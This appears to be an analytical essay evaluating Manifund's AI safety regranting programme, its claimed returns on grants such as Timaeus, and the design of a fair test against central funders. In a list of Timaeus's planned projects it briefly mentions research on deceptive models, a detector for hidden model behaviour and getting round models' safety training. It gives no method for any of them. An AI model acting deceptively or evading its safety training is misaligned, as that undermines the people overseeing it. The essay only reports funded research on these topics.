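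Becker and Evan Hubinger funded ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. Its founder, Jordan Schneider, had been running it part-time on $35,000 a year, and the regrants let him do less consulting. Becker thought philanthropists avoided China because they lacked expertise and feared the politics. ChinaTalk translated an interview with the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek before the company became big news in the West in January 2025, and its subscribers rose from 26,000 to 51,000 by that spring. Western interest in Chinese AI was also rising, so the growth can't all be credited to the regrants.

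The WMDP benchmark is the easiest success to verify, because other researchers use it. Manifund calls it the standard test in research on making models forget hazardous knowledge, and later work on keeping dangerous biology out of training data also used it. According to Manifund's *Removing Hazardous Knowledge from AIs*, Dan Hendrycks recommended $280,000, but only $190,000 remained in the shared pot for regrantors, and staff apologised for raising false expectations. The 2026 review describes the benchmark as the project of a PhD student and an undergraduate, but MATS lists Hendrycks as a co-author of the paper, so this was another regrant to work the regrantor contributed to.

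Manifund admits that the Apollo grant is less exciting than the others because Open Philanthropy and SFF had already given $2 million. Regrantors supplied about 14 per cent of Apollo's early money. Apollo has since grown from eight people to about forty and has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release, but it would very probably have existed without the regrantors' money.

### How $143,000 became $7.6 million

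Manifund claims that the Timaeus regrants alone repaid everything its regrantors had ever given away. Its *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) compares the $7.6 million from the 53-fold return described earlier with a regranting budget of $5.2 million to date. The calculation treats the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023, about 24 per cent of it from regrantors, as a single funding round. It compares that sum with $32 million, the 20 per cent of Resolution's $160 million grant that Manifund credits to Timaeus.

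This is the same as giving the regrantors 24 per cent of the $32 million. The 2023 donors therefore share the whole $32 million, and those who supported Timaeus in 2024 and 2025 get nothing, although Coefficient gave $3.5 million in 2025 alone.

The 20 per cent is a modest guess. Resolution announced a founding team of seven, four of whom came from Timaeus, so a headcount would give Timaeus 57 per cent. Manifund chose a lower figure because much of the credit may belong to Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, who leads the new organisation. The right share depends on how much Coefficient would have given Irving and his colleagues if Timaeus had never existed, which nobody outside Coefficient can know. If it would have given them $150 million, Timaeus deserves credit for about 6 per cent.

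The $160 million is also partly conditional. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base grant and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing the research needs. If Manifund had counted only the base, the multiple would be 36 and the regrants would be worth $5.15 million, just short of the budget they are supposed to repay.

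The calculation also leaves out dilution. When a startup issues new shares to raise money, existing owners' shares become a smaller fraction of the company. If Timaeus sold the same fraction f of its "impact equity" every year, as Manifund assumes, the rounds of 2024, 2025 and 2026 would have left the 2023 donors with (1 − f)³ of their original stake. If f is 20 per cent, they keep 51 per cent, so the multiple falls from 53 to 27 and the regrants are worth $3.9 million.

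| Share of the grant credited to Timaeus | Manifund's method | With dilution | With dilution, base grant only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3.8 million | $2.0 million | $1.3 million |
| 20% | $7.6 million | $3.9 million | $2.6 million |
| 50% | $19.1 million | $9.8 million | $6.6 million |

At Manifund's own figure of 20 per cent, the stake covers the $5.2 million only if each later round sold no more than about 12 per cent of the company. Even the lowest figure in the table is nine times what the regrantors gave, so the grant looks very good on this measure under any of these assumptions, but the claim that it paid for the entire programme is much less secure.

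### Whether money raised later measures impact

All of these figures depend on the assumption that a large later grant means the early work was valuable. Coefficient's decision is some evidence of that, since its staff had supported Timaeus for a year and presumably knew its research. But the size of a grant also depends on what the plan costs. Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years, intends to buy a lot of computing power, and pays well above usual nonprofit salaries. Its founders describe their research as a set of bets that could all fail. By this measure, a cheaper plan with the same prospects would have given the 2023 donors a lower return, and the WMDP benchmark, which has no reported later funding, would have returned nothing.

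Money for AI safety also became much more plentiful. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on course for over $1 billion in 2026. An organisation that only kept its share of this budget would have received about six times as much in 2026 as in 2024. Dividing by that growth reduces Manifund's multiple from 53 to about 9, and the diluted multiple from 27 to less than 5. This adjustment is too large if the budget grew because the projects got better. Coefficient says it is finding many opportunities it is excited about, though it calls its dollar figures only a proxy for that.

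Later funding can be a misleading measure of whether a regrant turned out well. Richardson listed the $200,000 regrant for Epoch AI's confidential benchmark as a poor fit. Coefficient has since renewed its support for Epoch with $68 million over three years, more than double what it gave over the previous four. Judged by later funding, the regrant would count as a success, but the renewal is not evidence of whether the benchmark did good or harm.

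Regrantors who know that donors will judge them this way also have a reason to back whatever Coefficient is likely to fund next. Manifund suggests that donors look at which regrantors have had the best returns before deciding where to give. If donors did this, regrantors would have less reason to find projects that central funders undervalue, which is much of the point of the programme. Becker, who made the regrants to two of the listed successes, ChinaTalk and Long, said in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* that he meant to use his budget to improve the funding ecosystem, not to maximise the apparent return on his own regrants.

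A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Manifund (2026) also posted the calculation, proposed a more modest way to reward early funders. A small funder who gave an organisation $50,000 would get it back if Coefficient later gave the same organisation $500,000. Speculation grants already work like this within SFF's rounds, but here the repayment would not depend on joining a particular scheme. The commenter thought this would help if small funders were faster than large ones and did more good per dollar. For Timaeus, it would have returned $143,000 for regrantors to use again, without anyone having to estimate what the research was worth.

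The research itself is more direct evidence than a multiple of 53, because it is what the regrantors paid for. In 2023 Timaeus asked for money to find out whether "developmental interpretability", the study of how structure forms inside a neural network during training, was a workable approach to AI safety. Richardson thought it had turned out to be, citing numerous papers and talks at three leading AI companies, though he said he was not well placed to judge the approach himself.

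### What a few months' head start was worth

Timaeus had chances of funding besides the regrants. According to its original Manifund proposal, it had secured no other money but had already applied to Lightspeed and SFF. SFF's grant arrived later in the autumn. Richardson puts it at $500,000 and Manifund's later account puts it at $455,000. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have got this money without the regrants.

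Jesse Hoogland, who led the project, says Manifund's support let the team start months earlier. He is also fairly sure that public backing from known experts helped persuade SFF and others. Hubinger, the main regrantor, had mentored Hoogland at MATS, so other funders could learn something from his support that they could not have learned from the proposal.

Manifund argues that starting a safety project three months earlier is really valuable, citing *AI 2040*, a forecast in which the leading AI company is three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates its own research. But the three months in the forecast are a gap between competitors at a critical moment, while the project's three months are extra time for a small research group years before. Starting earlier helps at the critical moment only by making the group's work more advanced by then.

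Timaeus received its first regrants about 34 months before the merger. If it would otherwise have started three months later, a rough estimate is that the regrants added about 9 per cent to its working time. On Manifund's measure, 9 per cent of the $32 million is about $2.8 million, compared with the $7.6 million Manifund claims. The true gain could be larger, because with a delay Timaeus would have lost its latest three months of progress, when it had more staff and experience than at the start. It could be smaller if Hoogland and his colleagues would have done some of the work unpaid while they waited.

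Coefficient makes a better general argument for early money. It says organisations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years. This is a reason to value Manifund's speed, but it applies equally to a central funder that can move quickly. Coefficient, for example, took six weeks from its first conversation with Resolution to confirming the grant.

### The best cases and the average

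Manifund argues that charitable giving depends on a few great successes, so looking at these can prove the value of the programme. That is true if the successes are worth enough to cover the cost of all the other grants. If Timaeus were worth $7.6 million and the other 200 projects on Manifund's dashboard were worth nothing, the programme would have returned about $1.50 per dollar. At Timaeus's diluted value of $3.9 million, it would have returned 77 cents. Manifund's argument would then depend on the other successes, which it has mostly not tried to value.

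For Apollo, it estimates a tenfold return by comparing the early grants with the $20 million it thinks the organisation raised in 2026. Manifund's own figures give a multiple of about 8.6, again before dilution. The money raised in 2026 was also an investment in a company, so investors may have been paying partly for expected profits.

Choosing the best cases afterwards also makes luck look like skill. Suppose each of the 201 projects had a 1 per cent chance of leading to something as big as Resolution, no matter who chose it. There would be an 87 per cent chance that at least one did. The regrantor who funded it would seem exceptionally skilled, even if any informed person would have done as well. The top project is also likely to be overvalued, since a project often tops a list of rough estimates partly because its own estimate is too high.

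Manifund did not explain why its list leaves out the sixth and seventh regrants in Claude's ranking. All six entries on the list date from the programme's first two years and total about $741,000, or 24 per cent of the roughly $3.1 million that regrantors gave in that period. Many of the projects that received the rest of the money may have gone well, but donors cannot tell from the review.

The yearly review of AI safety research, one of Richardson's three favourites of 2025, is also missing. Regrantors gave $9,000 towards its 2024 edition, then Open Philanthropy added $5,000 and other donors $12,000. That edition came out but got about half as many upvotes as the previous one, and a planned version for policymakers never appeared. The spare money went to the next edition. Neel Nanda, one of the two regrantors, was less positive about the grant than Richardson was.

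### Grants that suited the programme less well

Manifund distinguishes a good project from a good regrant. Richardson looks for early-stage projects that need money quickly, that Open Philanthropy might miss, and where the regrantor knows something other funders do not. He thought developmental interpretability qualified because it was new, the team had a detailed plan, and the approach would matter a great deal if it worked. Hubinger also knew things about Hoogland that other funders did not.

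His three poor fits were the Epoch benchmark, AI Frontiers and SaferAI, a French organisation that works on managing AI risks. Adam Gleave, the former donor lottery winner, gave SaferAI $100,000 in February 2025. Richardson thought its leaders had little experience given how fast it was growing, a concern that Gleave and SaferAI had both raised. A grant helps an organisation less if it lacks management capacity as well as money. Richardson was happier with one possible use of the grant, paying the director's salary.

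Gleave stood by the grant. He said that SaferAI was one of very few policy groups to have gained any influence in the European Union, and the only one he could think of in France. He also said that it could not take Open Philanthropy's money, which matters because Manifund's advice makes an exception for projects that its largest potential competitor cannot fund. But SaferAI says on its Manifund page that it has several institutional and private funders whom it can't name publicly, so readers cannot judge how much difference the $100,000 made.

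Chen saw warning signs in these cases, such as a large grant from one busy regrantor to a well-funded organisation, but was careful not to turn them into rules. A large bet on one project can be right, an established organisation may use another dollar better than a new organisation would, and people are often busy because they are competent and well connected. He also noted that most regrants come from a single regrantor.

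The successes show he was right to be careful. Hendrycks's WMDP grant was large and came from one of the busy regrantors Chen had in mind, acting alone. Apollo's grant was larger still, and Apollo had $2 million. The two grants make up $525,000 of the $741,000 on Manifund's list. The signs are more useful for finding grants that other funders could have made than for predicting which projects will go well, and they come from only three examples.

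Waiting for a second regrantor can also delay grants. Chen remembers a "regrantor game of chicken" over Timaeus and Apollo, in which everyone thought the projects were obviously good but nobody knew whose budget should pay for them. Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)* (2023) reports that Hubinger, Tristan Hume and Marcus Abramovitch jointly agreed to give Apollo its first $310,000. For Timaeus, a staff member considered offering a dominance assurance contract to get regrantors to commit. Waiting evidently threatened the programme's speed, which Manifund presents as its main advantage, even though the dozen or so regrantors could talk to each other.

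### What the reviews leave out

Neither review describes a regrant that failed. Richardson criticised the regrants he considered poor fits for how they used the programme, before they had time to produce results. AI Frontiers had only just launched, and SaferAI had received its money about two months earlier. It would be surprising if none of the 201 mostly early-stage projects had failed, and it would suggest that regrantors were taking too little risk.

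At least one regrant went to someone whose project had failed. Gleave wrote in a comment that he supported Alex Lintz, who had taken a career risk to start an organisation that "didn't pan out". Gleave called this normal for new ventures and wanted Lintz to have further chances. He seems to have made the grant after the organisation failed, since he added that he would not usually pay for such work retroactively. This is a rare case of a regrantor paying for a reasonable attempt rather than a good result.

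Timaeus has a less successful grant of its own. After the first project, it asked Manifund's users for $670,000 to extend its funding from six months to about a year. Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp* proposed to apply its methods to practical safety problems. It received $80,680, and Timaeus' *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026) reports what became of the four planned projects:

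- A project on new ways to test models became a study that Timaeus never published, though some of its ideas went into a paper that AISI funded.
- Timaeus did not build the planned detector for hidden behaviour in models. Other researchers completed a similar project.
- Work on why training might favour deceptive models led to a position paper and to research that continues.
- Timaeus did not start the planned project on a way of getting round models' safety training, although it later studied related questions.

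Timaeus blames the funding it didn't receive and the ordinary changes of direction in research. Producing one substantial result and part of another with 12 per cent of the money it asked for is respectable. But the two reviews cover only the 2023 regrants, which were followed by far more funding, and not the later round, whose results were mixed.

Grantees' closing reports are more useful here than readers' comments, since they appear on the public project pages beside the original proposals. The comments on the Timaeus calculation are about rewarding early funders, and Schneider's comment on Richardson's review thanks Manifund for backing him. For the 185 regrants of the first two years, somebody could read the project pages, record which projects finished what they had proposed, and ask the recipients who never reported whether they had finished. This would take a few weeks and would produce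 the failure rate that both reviews lack.

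## Testing whether regrantors choose better than central funders

To test whether Manifund's regrantors choose better than a central funder's staff, someone would need to define "better" and compare the two groups' failure rates on similar grants.

### Four ways to be better

A donor with $100,000 to give should care most about how much good another $100,000 would do through each funder. A central funder's past record can be a poor guide to this. Its grants may have done very well on average, but it may do little with extra money because it has already paid for the projects it likes best.

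Regrantors could also be better at finding projects that others missed, decide faster, or use less time and money per decision. Finding missed projects raises value per dollar directly. Faster decisions raise it only if a delay would have changed the outcome, for example because a candidate would have taken another job. Estimates of the time used per decision should include applicants' time as well as grantmakers'.

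Some regrants go to projects that a central funder would have paid for anyway. Call the share of regranted money that does this *a*. Each of these regrants leaves the central funder with money for its next project, which does *m* of good per dollar. If the other regrants do *r* of good per dollar, a regranted dollar does on average

a × m + (1 − a) × r

and beats a dollar given to the central funder by

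(1 − a) × (r − m).

Overlap with central funders therefore shrinks the advantage of regranting but can't reverse it. If *r* is 50 per cent higher than *m*, the gain is 25 per cent when half of the money overlaps and 10 per cent when 80 per cent does. Nobody seems to have measured *r* or *m* in AI safety. The formula also assumes that the central funder promptly spends what it saves. If the money stays unspent for another year, as Muehlhauser says it often does, *m* is lower and regranting looks better.

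### Reasons to expect a difference

Manifund claims that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. A regrantor starts with the best of the few projects they know well, while the professional has already funded their top choices. A regrantor who knows of a good project the professional has never seen can therefore make the better grant without having better judgment. Manifund adds that a foundation grows slowly because it has to hire, train and manage people it trusts, whereas a donor can quickly give a larger budget to a regrantor who has done well.

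The argument is plausible for a regrantor's first $100,000 but weaker for their fourth. Neel Nanda gave away about $450,000 in Manifund's 2025 cycle, and some of it went to organisations that any professional would know. A fair test should therefore measure how the quality of a regrantor's choices changes as they spend more.

Critics of regranting worry that part-time regrantors spend too little time on each grant. Manifund hopes regrantors will spend at least five hours a month, or 60 hours a year. The average grant in the 2025 cycle was about $14,000, so a regrantor with a $100,000 budget could make about seven grants and spend roughly eight hours on each, including time spent on projects they turn down. SFF's recommenders officially have only minutes for each application. Coefficient's investigators probably spend longer on a grant than a regrantor does, but their grants are far larger.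 The criticism may be right about large regrants, but it is weak for small ones.

A more serious problem is that regrantors often see proposals after other funders have turned them down. Suppose 40 of 100 proposals are good, and a central funder supports 80 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad. It makes 38 grants, of which 84 per cent are good, and leaves 8 good proposals and 54 bad ones. An equally accurate regrantor choosing from these would fund about six good projects and five bad ones. Its success rate would be only 54 per cent, even though the six good projects would otherwise have had no money.

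When regrantors and central funders consider the same projects, comparing their success rates favours whoever chooses first. Regrantors avoid this problem when they find projects that never applied for funding, but many know the same people as central grantmakers and are likely to hear about the same projects.

### A baseline from the Long-Term Future Fund

No direct comparison of regrantors and central funders in AI safety seems to exist. The FTX Future Fund's staff compared their own funding models, but relied on impressions of grants that were mostly a few weeks old. SFF's rounds come closer because a speculation grantor and a later panel judge the same application. The two mostly agree on funding, but the panel knows about the earlier grant, and agreement doesn't show that either was right.

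The most useful baseline comes from Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021). Sempere looked up grants from the Long-Term Future Fund's (LTFF's) November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. The grants were small and speculative, averaging $35,000, and the recipients had at least two years to produce something. In the April 2019 round, the fund's managers combined independent votes with a discussion to reach consensus (Long-Term Future Fund, *April 2019*, 2019).

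| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Too little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 per cent, met or exceeded expectations. If all six unknown projects had gone well, the figure would be 74 per cent. Sempere at first took a lack of information as a sign of failure, but then followed up on some of these grants and learned that the recipients had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Even leaving aside the unknown outcomes, the sample is so small that the fund's true success rate could easily be anywhere from about 30 to 67 per cent.

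Sempere worked alone, mostly from brief web searches, and left out five grants worth $195,000 because of possible conflicts of interest. His ratings also depended on what he expected of each grant. A grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, counted as more successful than expected because his average views had grown from about 20,000 to 107,000. A $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow counted as successful because the centre had survived. An evaluator who expected more of regrantors could rate the same results as failures.

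Sempere found the overall result intuitively disappointing but noted that it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. A funder that backs long shots should have many failures, so a higher success rate could reflect excessive caution. Anyone using these figures as a baseline would have to measure the value of the successes as well as their number.

### How often expert reviewers agree

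Research funders outside AI safety have much better data on how experts judge proposals. *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) used 48 applications for the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Half had won funding at the first attempt and half only after revision. In the study, 412 scientists each scored the original versions of three applications, so each application had about 26 reviewers.

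The researchers calculated the reliability of the scores, the share of their variation that comes from differences between the proposals. If a single review has reliability *r*, the average of *k* reviews has reliability

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Three reviewers, the usual number at the NIH, together had a reliability of about 0.2, which implies about 0.08 for one reviewer. Reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers. The study may understate the reliability of ordinary review, since every application in it was good enough to win funding eventually, and the reviewers did not discuss their scores, as an NIH panel would.

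A newer and much larger study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), found higher but still low agreement. It analysed about 89,000 of the 134,991 reviews it collected from four Norwegian funders. A single review had a reliability of between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the funder. The funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15 per cent more than others, though the researchers had predicted they would disagree less.

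Reliability is also the expected correlation between the average scores of two separate panels. If two panels each pick their top-scoring tenth of the same proposals, and the scores follow a normal distribution, they will share about 17 per cent of their picks when reliability is 0.2 and about a third when it is 0.5. Regrantors would therefore choose many projects that central funders had passed over even if neither group had special knowledge, so different choices alone are weak evidence that regrantors know something central funders don't.

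Reviewers seem to disagree most about the strongest applications, where their decisions matter most. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed about funding for 81 to 82 per cent of the poorer applications but only 33 to 35 per cent of the top-scoring ones. More expert pairs agreed no more often. If the same is true in AI safety, regrantors and central staff would reject most of the same weak proposals and differ mainly over the strong ones.

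Reviewers could also agree and still be wrong. In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) found that the scores of successful NIH applications predicted later results only among the very best-scoring grants. The NIH evidence is about long applications from established laboratories. A proposal from a new AI safety researcher usually gives a reviewer less to go on, so there is little reason to expect reviewers to agree more.

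### Programme directors who overrule the reviewers

The closest large study of individual discretion is about ARPA-E, a US government agency that funds energy technology. Outside experts score each proposal, but a programme director, usually a technical expert on a three-year term, decides which to recommend. The head of the agency almost always follows that advice. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) examined 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015 and 165 finished projects that had received $393 million.

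Fifty-five per cent of the proposals that programme directors chose would have missed the cut if the agency had simply taken the highest average scores in each programme. Directors tended to pick proposals that at least one reviewer rated highly, even when another reviewer gave a low score.

The low-scoring choices did about as well as the others. They were 5.5 percentage points less likely to lead to a publication and 2.6 points more likely to lead to a patent application, but both differences were well within the margin of error. That margin was wide, ranging for publications from about 20 points less likely to 9 points more likely. In one comparison, projects that received a very low score from one reviewer were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application.

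The study can't show that directors chose better than reviewers would have, because nobody observed what the rejected high-scoring proposals would have achieved. Publications and patents within six years are also a poor measure for an agency that hopes to transform the energy system. The result does suggest that letting one expert overrule a panel does no large, obvious harm. It applies best to a central funder's own programme staff, because ARPA-E's directors worked there full-time and read several outside reviews before deciding, which few regrantors can do.

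### One enthusiastic partner in a venture capital firm

The practice of venture capital firms is an argument for letting one person decide even when the others disagree. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2020) surveyed 55 of the largest US firms for *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation* and received 35 replies. For the earliest investments, 60 per cent let a single partner go ahead whatever the others think, and another 30 per cent do so unless someone vetoes it. These firms usually require broader agreement for later investments.

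Their explanation is that returns are heavy-tailed, with a few investments worth far more than all the rest. In their model, each partner sees a different feature of a startup, such as its team or its product. An enormous success usually has one extraordinary feature and several mediocre ones, so most partners see nothing special and a majority vote rejects it. In an example with five partners making 25 investments, the chance of at least one investment returning ten times its cost is 55.7 per cent if one enthusiast can approve an investment, 20.2 per cent under majority voting and 15 per cent if everyone must agree. If investments succeed independently, the chance for each one is about 3.2 per cent with one enthusiast and 0.9 per cent with a majority.

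The earlier model of the unilateralist's curse favoured averaging the judges' opinions because it assumed that they all estimated the same thing and made ordinary-sized errors. *Catching outliers* (Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, 2024) also finds that ordinary voting does better when extreme values are rare. The two models therefore disagree about what the projects are like. Regranting gains a lot if one person's strong enthusiasm for an AI safety project is a good sign of exceptional value, but loses if that enthusiasm is usually a mistake.

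The survey didn't measure returns, so the firms' practice doesn't prove that the rule works. In the model, the rule's advantage disappears if partners push pet projects, and the regrant to AI Frontiers shows why AI safety donors might worry about that. Grants can also do harm, whereas investors risk only their money. If a few projects are extremely harmful, then by the same reasoning it may make sense to pay attention to the one person who is strongly alarmed. The rule used by the 30 per cent of firms with a veto could let one enthusiast back a project and one alarmed person block it.

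### What people do when one vote is enough

People seem to become more careful when they know their approval is decisive. Piezunka and Schilke, in *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure*, describe a venture capital firm whose partners became much less willing to vote yes after it began to let one partner approve an investment. To test this, they randomly assigned teams of MBA students to rules requiring one or two yes votes, and asked them to vote on nine startups. The 70 students whose single vote was enough voted for 2.86 startups on average, compared with 3.89 for the 70 whose teams needed two votes.

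Piezunka and Schilke then ran an online version with 351 people, most of them working adults. Participants approved 3.74 startups on average when one vote was enough, 4.22 when two were needed and 4.65 when three were.

A rough calculation suggests that the extra caution corrects only part of the bias towards funding. If the students' votes were independent and every startup were equally attractive, a team of five needing two votes would fund 72 per cent of the startups. If one vote were enough, the team would fund 94 per cent with the same voting and 85 per cent with the more cautious voting, so the caution removes about 40 per cent of the increase. Regrantors might be more cautious than students playing for a class grade, or less cautious if they feel pressure to spend their budgets.

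Some reformers want public agencies to try "golden tickets", which give an individual reviewer special power over a proposal. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, calls the idea promising and suggests pilots, so it evidently considered the question open. IFP's *Lab-Directed R&D at the National Labs* (2025) also praises a US programme that lets government laboratories choose some of their own research, and credits it with early support for work that led to a Nobel Prize. Like Manifund's list of successes, this example shows that delegation can produce excellent results, but not how often central funders would have produced them too.

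### A fair test

A convincing test would have regrantors and central staff choose from the same proposals with the same budget. It could run as follows:

1. Applicants fill in one form, and regrantors and staff add projects they have found themselves. The organisers record who found each project but hide this from the judges.
2. Regrantors and staff choose separately. Each may use private knowledge, but nobody sees the other side's choices until everyone has finished.
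3. A donor pays for the projects that both sides chose. For those that only one side chose, the organisers draw lots, so that chance decides which get the money.
4. After two or three years, assessors who don't know who chose a project, or whether it won the draw, score what its team achieved.
5. The organisers compare the results of the two sides' choices, and compare winners of the draw with losers.

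Projects that both sides chose add the same amount to each side's result, so the comparison depends only on the projects they disagreed on. The draw also measures counterfactual impact, because if the losing projects do nearly as well as the winners, the money made little difference. Losing projects might find funding elsewhere, but that is part of the counterfactual, since it would show that other funders were willing to fund them.

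Organisers can use the records from the first step to compare separately how well regrantors and staff find projects. Without this comparison, the test would measure only judgment and leave out the ability to find projects, which is the main reason for having regrantors. Organisers could also record the hours each side spent and the date of each decision, which would settle most questions about cost and speed within one round.

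Assessors should score what a team produced, even if it differs from the proposal. Azoulay and Li's *Scientific Grant Funding* describes a US government grant to Ronald Rivest, then a young MIT professor, for work on "concrete computational complexity". Rivest and two colleagues used it to develop RSA, an encryption method that laid the foundation for secure internet commerce. Assessors should not treat later funding as evidence of success, though Manifund did so with Timaeus. Hiding who funded a project from assessors will be hard on Manifund, where anyone can look it up, so they might need summaries written by someone else.

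### How many grants it would take

Because a few successes dominate, the test might need to be very large. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two sides' true success rates. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 per cent chance of reporting one that doesn't exist, a simple test needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

projects on each side. Manifund's regrantors funded 88 projects in the 15 months of the 2025 cycle, or about 70 a year.

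| What counts as success | Central funder | Regrantors | Projects per side | Years at the 2025 pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting expectations | 48% | 60% | 270 | 4 |
| Outstanding result, large gap | 0.9% | 3.2% | 590 | 8 |
| Outstanding result, small gap | 2% | 3% | 3,800 | 54 |

The first row starts from Sempere's figure for the LTFF, and the second uses the rates implied by the venture capital example. The other rates are invented. Every test in the table would need another two or three years for results to appear. The test in the last row would also cost about $86 million on each side, at the 2025 average of $23,000 in total grants per project. In a smaller test, even a 50 per cent higher rate of outstanding successes would be very hard to detect.

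A smaller test could have assessors compare pairs of projects, one chosen by a regrantor and one by a central funder, and say which achieved more. Optimism's voters found this kind of judgment easier than putting a number on each project. Detecting that assessors preferred the regrantors' project 60 per cent of the time would take about 195 pairs, a number Manifund could reach in about three years. Because this test measures the typical project, regrantors could lose most of the comparisons and still be better overall if they found the one project that mattered most.

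No affordable test would measure catastrophic harm from grants, because such harm is too rare. Even if regrantors did better than central funders in a test, a regranting programme would still need safeguards against dangerous grants.

Evaluators could start with grants that already have results. Manifund's regrantors funded at least 113 projects in 2023 and 2024, and the LTFF has published most of its grants from 2022 and early 2023. Evaluators could match projects by size and subject and score both sets the same way. Without random assignment, the two groups may have started with different proposals. With 113 projects on each side, evaluators could reliably detect only gaps in success rates of about 18 percentage points or more. Having two evaluators spend three hours each on all 226 projects, at $50 an hour, would cost about $68,000, a little over 1 per cent of what Manifund's regrantors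 have given away. Sempere's precaution of publishing totals while keeping most individual verdicts private would make it easier for grantees to admit that a project had failed.
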